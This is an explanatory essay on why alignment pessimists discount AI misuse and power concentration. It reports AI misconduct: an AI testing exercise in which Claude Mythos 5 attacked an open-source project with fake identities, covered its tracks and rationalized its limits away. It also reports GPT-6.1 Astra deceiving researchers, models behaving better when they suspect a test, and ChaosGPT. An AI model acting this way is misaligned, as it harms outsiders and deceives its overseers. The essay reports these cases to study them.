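# Why pessimists about alignment give misuse and power concentration little weight

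## What do alignment pessimists believe about the sources of AI risk?

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals people intend. Alignment pessimists think that aligning a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, is nearly impossible with the methods and time now available. The best known are Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has studied the problem for two decades. Their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) presents this view to a general audience.

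Many people who worry about AI worry mainly that terrorists, hackers, dictators or a handful of companies will control it. Alignment pessimists give these fears much less weight because they predict that nobody will be able to control a superintelligence, including a dictator who builds one. Outsiders can easily mistake this view for indifference to terror or tyranny.

### The basic terms

A superintelligence far exceeds the best humans at nearly every cognitive task, including strategy and research. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 introduction to the subject, describes it as at least equivalent to a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed. They would fit about two hundred years of thinking into a week, though experiments in the physical world would slow them down. In a Clearer Thinking podcast interview, *Could an international agreement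 protect us from dangerous AI?* (2026), MIRI's chief executive, Malo Bourgon, described a larger gap between superintelligence and humans, comparing it to the gap between an average person and a mouse or an ant. Sub-superintelligent AI adds greatly to human power but is too weak to overpower humanity on its own. Bourgon does not think that today's chatbots threaten human existence.

An AI is misaligned when it pursues goals that nobody meant it to have. A goal in this sense doesn't require feelings. Stockfish, a chess program, has the goal of winning in that it keeps steering towards a win whatever its opponent does. Soares gave a small present-day example of misalignment in an earlier episode of the same podcast, Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025). Some chatbots have fed the delusions of users who were sliding into psychosis. When asked in the abstract how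 to treat such a user, the chatbot sensibly answers that the user should get some sleep. In the real conversation it feeds the delusions instead, although its makers have told it to stop.

A misalignment catastrophe is a disaster caused by a powerful misaligned AI system, and it requires no malice. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) compares this to how people treat orangutans. Most people wish orangutans well, but people still destroy their forests for the land.

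Misuse means people deliberately using AI to do serious harm. The usual example is a terrorist group that uses a chatbot to help make a pathogen. *Alignment is not all you need* adds cyberattacks and drone warfare, and includes criminal gangs and disturbed individuals among the possible culprits. Power concentration means that a person, company or state gains lasting and unaccountable control with the help of AI. Coups ordinarily need the cooperation of soldiers and officials. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* describes how military and government leaders could remove that need by replacing those people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders.

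Misuse differs from an accident in that someone intended the harm. *Isn't the real concern that people will misuse AI?*, an answer written for beginners, classifies misalignment as an accident, like a fire that spreads and burns down a city or a reactor meltdown.

Alignment also has two senses, and much of the argument over misuse depends on which one a writer means. An intent-aligned AI tries to do what its controller wants, whether that is good or bad, while a value-aligned AI pursues what is good for people in general, whoever gives the orders. If a president asked for the home addresses of the journalists most likely to cause trouble, an intent-aligned AI would compile the list and a value-aligned one would refuse.

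Intent alignment would make AI useful to a would-be tyrant. *Extreme power concentration* therefore assumes that somebody has solved alignment and that AI reliably does what its operators want. *Alignment to evil* similarly argues that an organisation able to set a superintelligence's goals may choose goals that serve only itself. Even people who accept all this disagree about what would happen next. Many expect that a future under one or a few such rulers would be terrible. *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages* (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence) is guardedly optimistic in reply, arguing that people tend to become better in good circumstances and that nobody's circumstances could be better than a near-omnipotent ruler's.

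For pessimists this whole debate comes too early. They do not expect anyone to get as far as intent alignment.

### The thesis

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if any company or group anywhere builds a superintelligence with anything remotely like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die" (quoted in Jakub Kraus's 2025 review of their book, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

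MIRI agrees, and argues that it doesn't matter whether a company or an army builds the superintelligence, or whether the builder is a liberal democracy or a dictatorship. With most powerful technologies, the builder controls the technology and can misuse it against rivals. MIRI argues that the builder of a superintelligence would not control it, writing that "the ASI has you." It likens superintelligence to a suicide bomb that goes off at an unpredictable time and destroys the rest of the world along with its maker.

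MIRI's research leadership puts the probability of human extinction at upward of 90% without an aggressive policy response in the near term. This estimate assumes that the world carries on roughly as it is, and MIRI believes that an effective worldwide ban could still prevent extinction. The figure is a judgement that MIRI's leaders would give if they had to name a number, and they didn't derive it from a model. The title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also leaves some room for survival. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online supplement, they compare the title to shouting "You'll die!" at a friend who is about to drink poison, which is the right warning even though a miracle cure is possible.

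Pessimists expect alignment to fail partly because of how modern AI is built. Engineers run a training process that adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs score well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the finished system has. Training rewards behaviour, and many different goals produce the same good behaviour while the system is weak and under observation. Soares compares this to the human taste for sugar and fat, which led our ancestors to nourishing food and, now that we have factories, leads us to Oreos. A small mismatch between the system's goals and the intended ones grows as the system gains intelligence and options. Pessimists also think engineers cannot rely on trial and error, because the first serious failure of a system that can kill everyone would leave nobody to fix it.

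Kraus finds the pessimists' argument unproven. Engineers can pause training, test the system and change their approach, which evolution never could. Weaker AIs might help to align stronger ones, and a misaligned AI might try to take over and fail. These doubts also apply to the pessimists' view that misuse deserves little weight, since that view depends on nobody being able to steer advanced AI.

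MIRI's essay distinguishes outer alignment, the problem of choosing a goal that would be safe for a superintelligence to pursue, from inner alignment, the problem of getting any chosen goal into the system at all. MIRI considers inner alignment the more fundamental problem. In its view, developers are so far from solving it that they could not even cause a disaster by giving a superintelligence a badly worded goal. By the same reasoning, someone who wants to enslave the world with a superintelligence must first solve inner alignment, just like someone who wants to cure cancer with it.

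### What pessimists would count as success

Yudkowsky is pessimistic about alignment even by a low standard of success. At the start of *AGI Ruin* (2022), he says he would accept a powerful AI that completes one pivotal task, big enough to stop anyone else from building a lethal AI, with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) He counts alignment as solved if anyone survives, and does not require a machine that provably holds exactly the right human values.

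By this standard, a superintelligence that obeyed a cruel dictator and kept a population alive for the dictator to rule would be a success. Yudkowsky doesn't draw that conclusion himself, and it would be unfair to infer that he approves of such a world, since he is only setting the minimum for a technical task. But the standard does show which problem he puts first. He thinks practically all of the difficulty lies in getting from certain death to something less than certain death, and that a team that had come that far could probably bring the risk under 5% with slightly more effort. He doesn't consider moral dilemmas on which reasonable people disagree an interesting part of the problem. For him, whose wishes the machine serves matters only if a project succeeds, and he sees no project on course to do so.

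He thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple methods that turned out to work. But they haven't had the century of trial and error it would take to find those methods. The pessimists' reason for setting aside the risk from tyrants therefore holds only while the methods are unknown. Once a civilisation had them, it would have to care a great deal about who got to use them.

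The low bar for success also makes Yudkowsky's thesis bolder than it may look. He forecasts that with present techniques no one will achieve even a significant chance of survivors, which is harder to defend than the fairly safe forecast that no one will give a machine perfect values. A critic can answer him by showing that some clumsy, half-successful method would leave people alive.

### Three claims about misuse

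When people say that pessimists don't worry about misuse, they can mean that pessimists think misuse is unlikely to end the world, less urgent than misalignment, or unimportant.

Pessimists think misuse of a superintelligence is unlikely to end the world, because they expect that nobody will be able to use one. MIRI's remark about whether people would have a superintelligence or it would have them implies this, and Bourgon, on Clearer Thinking, doubted that the idea of controlling a superintelligence makes sense. But this argument covers only superintelligence, and doesn't address what a death cult or a police state could do with a much weaker system that obeyed it. Concluding that misuse of AI in general is unlikely to end the world would require a separate argument about weapons, pathogens and how long dictatorships can last.

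In *Isn't it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, Soares argues most openly, on behalf of Yudkowsky as well, that misuse is less urgent than superintelligence. He thinks people who fear superintelligence should not campaign on more familiar issues instead, such as bioterrorists with chatbots or job losses, because listeners notice when speakers press an issue they privately consider secondary. He adds that measures against bioterrorism or deepfakes would do little to stop the race to superintelligence, although he allows for some overlap, and that time may be short. He recalls dinners at which guests brought up AI-assisted terrorists and an elected official replied that his own fears, about self-improving AI within three years, were much more urgent.

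None of this implies that a terrorist attack using AI would be minor. The argument from short timelines is also weaker than the rest of the case. Yudkowsky and Soares make little effort to predict dates, and MIRI wrote in 2025 that it would not rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. If it took that long, people would have many years to do harm with weaker systems.

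None of these pessimists claims that misuse does not matter. Soares says that bioterrorism and job loss are real issues in their own right, and MIRI's governance team counts misuse, war and lock-in among the core risks. Yudkowsky wrote about the abuse of power long before the book. *Moral hazards in AGI development* (Yudkowsky, 2016) considers the temptation for the directors of an advanced AI to declare themselves "God-Emperors". He gives this temptation as one reason to want, eventually, an AI that takes no orders from its programmers, and he warns anyone who proposes overseers to think hard about what will tempt them. But he ranks this concern below the safety problems, which he calls "far more difficult", and so he thinks the first advanced AI should not be this independent of its programmers.

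### Disagreements among pessimists

Alignment pessimists vary considerably in their confidence. According to Kraus, who thinks such confidence premature, Yudkowsky once told the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose that Roose had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. The research leadership at the institute Bourgon runs puts the risk of extinction without a strong policy response above 90%. Bourgon's own, looser estimate that things go very badly varies between about 25% and 75%, depending on the day, and even the low end worries him, as would boarding an aeroplane with a one-in-four chance of crashing. The three estimates do not measure quite the same thing.

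Even so, the spread in estimates affects how much weight misuse deserves. Someone who puts the probability of extinction through misalignment above 90% has less than 10% left for all other futures, including tyrannies. On one of his more optimistic days, Bourgon leaves up to 75%, and some of those futures contain a superintelligence that somebody can steer. He takes power concentration seriously as a problem that would remain after the technical one was solved. In the interview he sets out a hierarchy of problems: whether anyone can give an AI the intended goals and verify them, whether anyone knows which goals to give it, how to prevent others from building an unaligned rival, and who decides what the superintelligence does.

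Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who used to work at OpenAI, links misalignment and power concentration more closely. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he describes a future in which one to five companies each run a million copies of a few top AIs, so that about ten minds decide almost everything and whoever controls them no longer needs other people. He then asks who gets to decide what values those minds have, and answers that right now nobody does, because the alignment problem is unsolved.

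## Does misuse require an AI that obeys its user?

Pessimists about alignment worry little about misuse mainly because they think that if people can't choose what a superintelligence values, they can't use it against an enemy. Whether this justifies their lack of worry depends on how obedient an AI must be before someone can do serious harm with it. The AI systems of 2026 follow orders well enough to be useful, but they still do things that alarm their developers.

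### The argument in steps

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Ending the world with AI takes a superintelligence.
2. Misusing a superintelligence takes control of it.
3. Almost nobody could control a superintelligence with the methods and time now available.
4. So a catastrophe through misuse of a superintelligence is improbable.

Yudkowsky was already arguing along these lines in 2004, about al-Qaeda.

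People who debate AI risk online tend to compress this argument into a line or two. One forum commenter wrote that misuse becomes important if alignment is very easy, then added, "If it's hard, absence of misuse doesn't help." This goes a little further than the four steps. If alignment is as hard as pessimists think, then even if every malicious person lost interest in AI tomorrow, some well-meaning company would build a superintelligence and lose control of it, and everyone would die about as soon as they would have otherwise.

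The same commenter thought that misuse threatens extinction only once AIs are very powerful, and that by then what the AIs do without being told to is a threat too. The commenter still thought that if both dangers are significant, people have to deal with both and it hardly matters which is larger, because nobody gets a second try after extinction.

Another commenter was baffled that anyone could imagine humans controlling a superintelligence, and therefore saw no basis for worries about misuse and concentrated power. Someone replied with the example of a vastly improved chatbot that only ever predicts text. Asked how to become world leader, it would give detailed, practical advice but do nothing beyond answering. The first commenter doubted that anything less than a superintelligence could give such good advice, and said a superintelligence would be extremely hard to control. The reply was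 that this might be a failure of imagination, since twenty years ago many people would have expected any machine as capable as ChatGPT to act as an agent with its own aims, and ChatGPT turned out to have few such features.

The example is a fair challenge to the claim that nobody could control a superintelligence, since a system that only answers questions has fewer ways to resist its user. But it is much less convincing now that developers have turned text predictors into agents that work for days on their own. They did this because agents are more useful, and a would-be world leader would presumably want one for the same reason.

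### A ceiling on the probability

The argument has a simple mathematical core. Write C for the event that someone controls a superintelligence, and M for the event that someone causes a catastrophe by misusing one. If misuse takes control, M can happen only when C does, so M cannot be more probable than C:

P(M) ≤ P(C)

The exact probability of a catastrophe through misuse is P(M) = P(C) × P(M | C), where P(C) is the chance that someone has control and P(M | C) is the chance that such a catastrophe follows if they do.

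Suppose, for illustration, that a pessimist gives a 5% chance that anyone will control a superintelligence. Then misuse of a superintelligence has at most a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, however malicious the people who control it. If control leads to such a catastrophe one time in four, the chance is 1.25%. Someone who puts the chance of control at 60% and makes the same one-in-four assumption gets a 15% chance of catastrophe.

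These figures also give misuse's share of the total risk. If a superintelligence nobody controls always ends in catastrophe, as pessimists assume, then with a 5% chance of control, misalignment accounts for 95 percentage points of risk and misuse for 1.25, or about 1/77 of the total. With a 60% chance of control, misalignment accounts for 40 points and misuse for 15, more than a quarter of the total. A ceiling of 60% is too high to be very informative, so the argument can reassure only people who are already pessimists.

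Even people who put the chance of control at 5% need to be very sure of that figure for the ceiling to stay that low. Suppose someone thinks it 90% likely that the 5% figure is right and 10% likely that the 60% figure is right. The combined chance of control is 0.9 × 5% + 0.1 × 60%, or 10.5%. This more than doubles the ceiling, and over half of the new total comes from the 60% figure, which this person thinks is probably wrong.

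The ceiling also doesn't cover the harm people could do with weaker AI that obeys them, or by releasing an AI on purpose without controlling it. If misuse were the only danger from AI, a 5% chance of catastrophe would be more than enough reason to worry, and it looks small only in comparison with 95%.

The biggest difficulty is the word "control", which must have the same meaning throughout the argument. If it means that a superintelligence reliably does what its controller wants, year after year, then 5% may be a reasonable guess, but a person might do terrible harm without that kind of control. If it means enough influence over the AI to get one terrible thing done, then misuse certainly requires it, but the pessimists' reasons for choosing a figure as low as 5% were about reliable control.

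### How much obedience does harm take?

AI systems can obey a user only partly. Schneier on Security's *Why AI Needs a “Genie Coefficient”* (2026) describes cases in which an AI tries to comply with a request but does so in a way the user didn't want. Asked to buy a ticket, such an AI might start up cloud servers and pose as millions of buyers, which improves the user's odds and crowds out everybody else. This differs from plain failure, such as fetching the second quarter's figures when the user asked for the third's. A ticket tout might be delighted by the fake buyers, though an honest user would be appalled.

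An attacker can often tolerate far more unreliability than an honest user can. Suppose an AI carries out a destructive plan successfully in one attempt out of ten (the numbers are again invented). Someone who can make twenty independent attempts has about an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. If an honest company's AI stays out of serious trouble in 99 tasks out of 100, the company has only about a 13% chance of getting through 200 tasks without serious trouble. This comparison overstates the attacker's chances, because in real life a botched attempt can lead to an arrest. Even so, a terrorist could succeed with an AI that is far too unreliable for a hospital to use.

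A dictator who replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems, by contrast, needs those systems to obey for decades, and one bad failure could end the regime. So if AI systems are only partly obedient, there is more reason to worry about attacks than about permanent tyranny.

Pessimists can answer that partial obedience would not last in a superintelligence. If it followed 99 orders and then acted on a goal of its own, nobody would be able to give it another order. On this view, people can live with a partially obedient AI only while it is too weak to make its disobedience permanent.

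Someone who wants a catastrophe may need an AI to obey only one order. Pessimists themselves expect that a misaligned AI might behave well while it is weak and under observation. During that time it would presumably follow its user's instructions, possibly including harmful ones. To rule out such misuse, a pessimist has to argue that an AI will have stopped obeying users by the time it is strong enough to end the world at someone's request. That may be right, but the difficulty of alignment doesn't establish when an AI would stop obeying.

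### The Mythos 5 test

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found a case of partial obedience. Its *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise in which AI agents had to break into a simulated network and retrieve a protected piece of data. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. To see the most the models could do, it gave them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking. In 10 runs, an agent went beyond the exercise and took actions on the live internet that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 overstepped in nine of its 43 runs.

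In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into software that other people rely on, which is called a supply-chain attack. It submitted a harmful change to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created several fake identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to approve it. When someone publicly challenged the change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

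Nobody had told Mythos 5 to deceive anyone, or told it not to. AISI hadn't instructed the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people into granting access) because it had assumed that models with alignment training didn't need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task within its limits, but in others it had the instructions it needed and exceeded its limits anyway.

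Mythos 5 was very obedient in one way, since it pursued the goal its testers gave it with great persistence. But it lacked respect for limits, which UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) includes in its definition of alignment. A criminal who wanted malicious code in that project would have found most of this conduct useful, but some of it would have caused the criminal trouble. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to collaborate with other agents on the same task, and Mythos 5's use of Tor, an anonymity network, set off the alarm that led AISI to stop the exercise.

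Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in a simulation to find out what would have stopped the attack (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*). On long tasks, an AI agent works partly from a summary of what it has done so far. The researchers paused the run just before the attack and edited that summary to include evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and out of bounds, but after sixteen it still attacked in every trial. The researchers then added a section explicitly telling it not to attack, and it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

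The explicit ban worked 22 times out of 25, so Mythos 5 was far from uncontrollable. It also failed 12% of the time on about as plain an instruction as anyone could write. (Operators would normally put such a ban in their own instructions and not in a summary, and it might work better there.)

The model's written reasoning gives some idea of why the attacks continued. Mythos 5 often concluded that the maintainer was a simulated character, often on worthless grounds. For instance, it inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues catalogued the clearly invalid arguments and found that every one favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. They call this motivated reasoning and think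 the motive was probably to complete the assigned task, though they had no access to training details that might confirm it.

If they are right, this failure doesn't fit neatly into either misuse or misalignment. An AI that rationalizes ignoring its limits to finish a job is misaligned. It may also be more useful to a criminal, because some of those limits are meant to stop criminals. That is an inference, since AISI's testers were not criminals and had turned off the usual filters.

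Other models showed milder versions of the problem. In the replays, six of the seven models the researchers compared often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the wording of the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap between what they said and what they did.

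The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios around similar exercises and measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 tried in 60% of trials, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in 8%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four models tried in 1% of trials or fewer, and two of them never did. GPT-6 Astra's result is hard to interpret because in 89% of trials it correctly stated that its tool outputs were fabricated.

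### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI had planned to launch it in October, and people had expected it to be much better than its predecessor at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model failed to follow instructions during internal tests, tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and did things outside its assigned tasks.

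OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it didn't follow orders well enough to sell. Pessimists will point out that one of the best-funded laboratories in the world produced such a model despite having every incentive to make it obedient, and optimists that OpenAI noticed the fault before release. Both are right, but they disagree about whether developers would also notice the fault in a model clever enough to hide it. The public reports give no failure rates, so we can't tell how Astra compares with Mythos 5, or how useful it would have been to somebody with bad intentions.

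### Does the obedience of today's models count against the pessimists?

Critics of the pessimists can fairly point out that current models mostly do what they are told. The great majority of AISI's 122 runs went as intended, even with the filters off and internet access allowed. If engineers had no idea how to give an AI the goals they want, we might expect much worse results.

Pessimists usually reply that present models are too weak for their obedience to mean much. *The Problem* gives one reason to expect much stronger ones. Physical limits such as the width of the birth canal constrained human brains, but MIRI writes that giving an AI ten times the computing power is sometimes just a matter of connecting ten times as many chips. An AI could therefore become far more capable without anyone learning more about how to control it. And good behaviour in a weak model is little evidence of how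 it would act once it could get away with disobedience.

In an exchange in *I believe the security mindset is inappropriate for AI*, one participant insists that current systems are safe only because they are weak. The other disagrees, and thinks that training itself tends to correct bad goals, so a well-trained system will very probably have good ones by default. If the second participant is right, obedience should survive as AI grows stronger, whereas if the first is right, it may vanish quite suddenly.

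Good behaviour in weak models can't settle this, because both sides expect it. To use invented numbers again, suppose a pessimist thinks there was an 80% chance of seeing models as obedient as today's if alignment is nearly impossible, and a 95% chance if it is manageable. If they started out 90% sure that alignment is nearly impossible, they should be about 88% sure after seeing today's models. By the same reasoning, a single weak model's disobedience doesn't prove much either, so pessimists can't treat the Mythos 5 incident as confirmation.

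Trends are more informative. Pessimists expect trouble to grow with capability, and in some cases it did. Järviniemi and colleagues found more attacks as capability rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, and from GPT-5.5 through GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. They suggest this is partly because more capable models can get past more practical obstacles. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was an obstacle, such as being unable to open an account.

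Then the trend reversed at Anthropic, whose later models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, never or almost never attacked. This would be good evidence against the pessimists if better training were the cause. But the later models also suspected much more often that someone was testing their alignment, a suspicion that appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of trials. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about which explanation is right. AISI's researchers say they can't confidently credit better alignment. Pessimists have warned for years about models that behave well because they suspect a test, so until someone can separate the two explanations, the improvement is weaker evidence against them than it looks.

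A model can also become more dangerous while obeying more reliably. Anthropic called an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, its best-aligned to date and said it probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any model it had released. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* explains this with Anthropic's comparison to a skilled mountain guide, whom clients hire to take them to more dangerous places. People trust a capable model with bigger tasks, so its rare failures do more harm.

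Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judges severe misalignment across all of a model's behaviour to be very unlikely in its current models. One limitation it lists for that judgement is that capabilities and behavioural tendencies "might change suddenly with scale". Its argument starts with the claim that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", so its case for safety depends partly on what they cannot yet do. Anthropic concedes that it may be underestimating both these capabilities and how often models recognise tests.

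This reliance on limited capabilities supports the pessimists' most important point, because protection that comes from weakness disappears as models get stronger. But it gives them no reason to be relaxed about misuse in the meantime. A model too weak to break free of its makers can still be strong enough to help someone attack a power grid, and its weakness helps the attacker, who doesn't have to worry about losing control of it.

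## What if people release an AI on purpose or side with one?

A person could do harm with a superintelligence without controlling it, by building or stealing an AI that nobody can control and releasing it. If pessimists are right about what an uncontrolled superintelligence would do, this would be enough for someone who wanted everyone dead. The ceiling on the probability of misuse assumes that anyone who wants to do harm with a superintelligence must first control it, so it leaves out this case.

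In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released poison gas in the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, hoping to bring about the end of the world. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, open their discussion of malicious use with this attack and then consider people deliberately releasing AI. They argue that an AI agent, unlike a tool such as a hammer, acts by itself towards an open-ended goal, so a person can cause a disaster just by giving it a dangerous one. They think that releasing a powerful enough AI could cause mass destruction even if nobody had told it to hurt anyone.

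They expect that some people would want to do harm, perhaps including some who had lost their jobs to automation. Others would believe that AI development should go as fast as possible, or would grow so fond of a chatbot that they demanded its freedom. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists similar motives, but says it is very uncertain how common they are and whether people who have them could direct future AI systems to undermine human control.

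Hendrycks and colleagues also point out that sociopaths and psychopaths make up around 3% of the population. Hardly any of them ever attack crowds of strangers, so the risk depends more on how many people have access to a dangerous AI than on that figure. As an invented example, suppose each person with access has a one-in-a-million chance of releasing it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them does so is about one in ten thousand if a hundred people have access, and about 63% if a million do.

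### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, about a month after OpenAI released GPT-4, somebody told an AI agent to destroy humanity, establish global dominance and attain immortality. Inquirer's *ChaosGPT Says It Wants To “Destroy Humanity”* (2023) traces the experiment to an anonymous YouTuber who wondered whether ChatGPT could do such a thing. The agent, ChaosGPT, was a modified version of Auto-GPT, an open-source program that lets a language model write its own next instructions and so keep working without a human. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on the older GPT-3.5.

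ChaosGPT looked up nuclear weapons, tried to recruit other AI agents to help with its research and posted on Twitter. When Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to 'Destroy Humanity'*, ChaosGPT's only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

Hendrycks and colleagues treat ChaosGPT as a warning. They thought it was harmless because it couldn't make long-term plans, hack into computers, or survive and spread. Those limits have since weakened a good deal. Agents now work for days on their own, and Mythos 5 attacked a real software project. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) showed AI models copying themselves between test machines without human help. They name deliberate release by people as one of the threats.

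It is harder to know what ChaosGPT shows about human motives. Its maker could be fairly sure that it would fail, and someone who plays a prank with a weak chatbot wouldn't necessarily release an AI that could succeed. ChaosGPT also did what its maker asked, though badly, so it is an example of an obedient AI given terrible orders. The pessimists think a superintelligence would ignore such orders and destroy humanity for its own reasons.

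### People who want AI to succeed humanity

Some people think that AI should take over from humanity, or that it will and we should welcome it. Writers often call them successionists. Among the most eminent is Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in the field. In *Richard Sutton*, an interview by Dwarkesh Patel, he argues for the inevitability of succession in four steps:

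1. Humanity has no government or consensus that decides how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at human level and will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concludes that AI or AI-augmented humans will succeed us, and he encourages people to be proud of it. Patel accepts all four steps of the argument but doesn't find them comforting. He says that if we knew a future generation of humans would be Nazis, we would worry about handing power to them even though they were human. Sutton replies that most people have little influence over the world as it is, and that he is open to change because he thinks the present situation is "pretty bad". He adds that change should be voluntary rather than imposed. This suggests that he doesn't advocate releasing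 an AI against everyone's will, although it's hard to see how a species could volunteer to be replaced when many of its members object.

Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* relays a *Wall Street Journal* essay in which Sutton said that if humans really were holding the universe back from being the best it could be, their disappearance would be OK. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) quotes press reports that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" in 2015 for preferring humans to future digital life, and that Musk answered that he was indeed pro-human.

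Daniel Faggella, an AI market researcher, organised an invitation-only symposium in New York on building a "Worthy Successor" to humanity. According to Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he argues that consciousness may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, and that humans may not be the best creatures to carry it forward. If AI could spread consciousness much further and have kinds of bliss that we can't imagine, he thinks we should let it. The audience applauded loudly. People from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended, though attending doesn't mean they endorsed the theme. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that he wanted AI to remain a tool.

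Nobody seems to have counted the successionists. Vox's reporter considers their view influential and no longer fringe. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer quoted by Landymore, says that few people hold it but they are in very influential positions. In the statements above, the advocates mostly want people to build the AI and stop resisting what follows, and none of them proposes releasing one in secret.

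Pessimists have a good reply to Faggella. A successor would have to value conscious bliss to fill the universe with it, so somebody would first have to solve alignment. Pessimists think that a person who frees an AI hoping it will be a worthy successor makes the same mistake as a dictator who builds one hoping it will obey, and that only someone content with human extinction could expect to get what they wanted.

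### Alliances with an AI

People might also side with an AI in return for a share of what it gains. An AI too weak to seize power alone would benefit from money, computers and people who can sign contracts or command soldiers. It might offer a general or a company a place in the new order in exchange. The human partner would not control the AI, and might know that. The alliance only requires the partner to believe that the AI will keep its promises. A pessimist would expect the AI to drop its partner once it no longer needed help, but by then the partner would already have helped.

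Richard Ngo, who had studied the question at OpenAI, proposed to stop distinguishing misuse from misalignment and to speak instead of "misaligned coalitions", groups of humans and AIs that try to grab power illegitimately. He made the proposal in *Reframing AGI Threat Models* (2024), a short talk that he described as a provocation. He argued that as AIs become agents, misusing one will mean telling it to do something by itself, and that events after that instruction will look much the same as if the AI had thought of the plan.

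Ngo also argued that much of the technical work is the same. Monitoring what an AI does requires much the same machinery as monitoring what users ask of it. Detecting an AI waiting for a chance to turn on its makers resembles detecting a backdoor, a hidden trigger that someone has planted to change a model's behaviour. A secret message that one AI uses to set off bad behaviour in another resembles a jailbreak, an input that a human uses to get round a model's safeguards.

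Ngo thought that, for governments, a group's size and position mattered more than who was in charge of it. He thinks states have probably built most of the worst bioweapons and will have AI whatever companies publish, so someone who worries mainly about states might want open models to help with defence. People usually discuss AI and bioweapons with terrorists in mind, and conclude that companies shouldn't publish powerful models. Similarly, a misaligned AI on a server in the Bahamas poses a very different problem from one that a major military has deployed widely.

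Forethought similarly compares an AI takeover to a coup by people who do control their AI. In both, humanity develops superhuman AI and the AI seizes power. The only difference is whether it does so for itself or for a small group.

Ngo is right that the two kinds of technical work overlap, but they also conflict in one respect, which is easy to miss when they are put in a single category. Developers want an AI to refuse some human orders to prevent misuse, but they also want it to accept human orders, above all the order to shut down, so that it can be corrected if it is misaligned. If an AI accepts correction from whoever is operating it, someone who steals it will find it very easy to misuse.

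A government's ability to stop a coalition also depends on who leads it. If a human leads, police can arrest that person, and other members may desert out of fear. If the AI leads and has copies elsewhere, arresting its human helpers may achieve little. Ngo's definition also leaves out some of the cases in this section. ChaosGPT's maker was apparently curious and wasn't trying to grab power, and a successionist who builds an AI openly and legally may not be doing anything illegitimate.

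### Bob's business

Katja Grace had criticized the same categories four years earlier, using an example in which nobody breaks a law or means any harm. *Misalignment and misuse* (Grace 2020) begins with the usual way of sorting disasters, which is by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse, the people involved wanted it; in misalignment, the AI did but its creators didn't; in an accident, nobody in power did.

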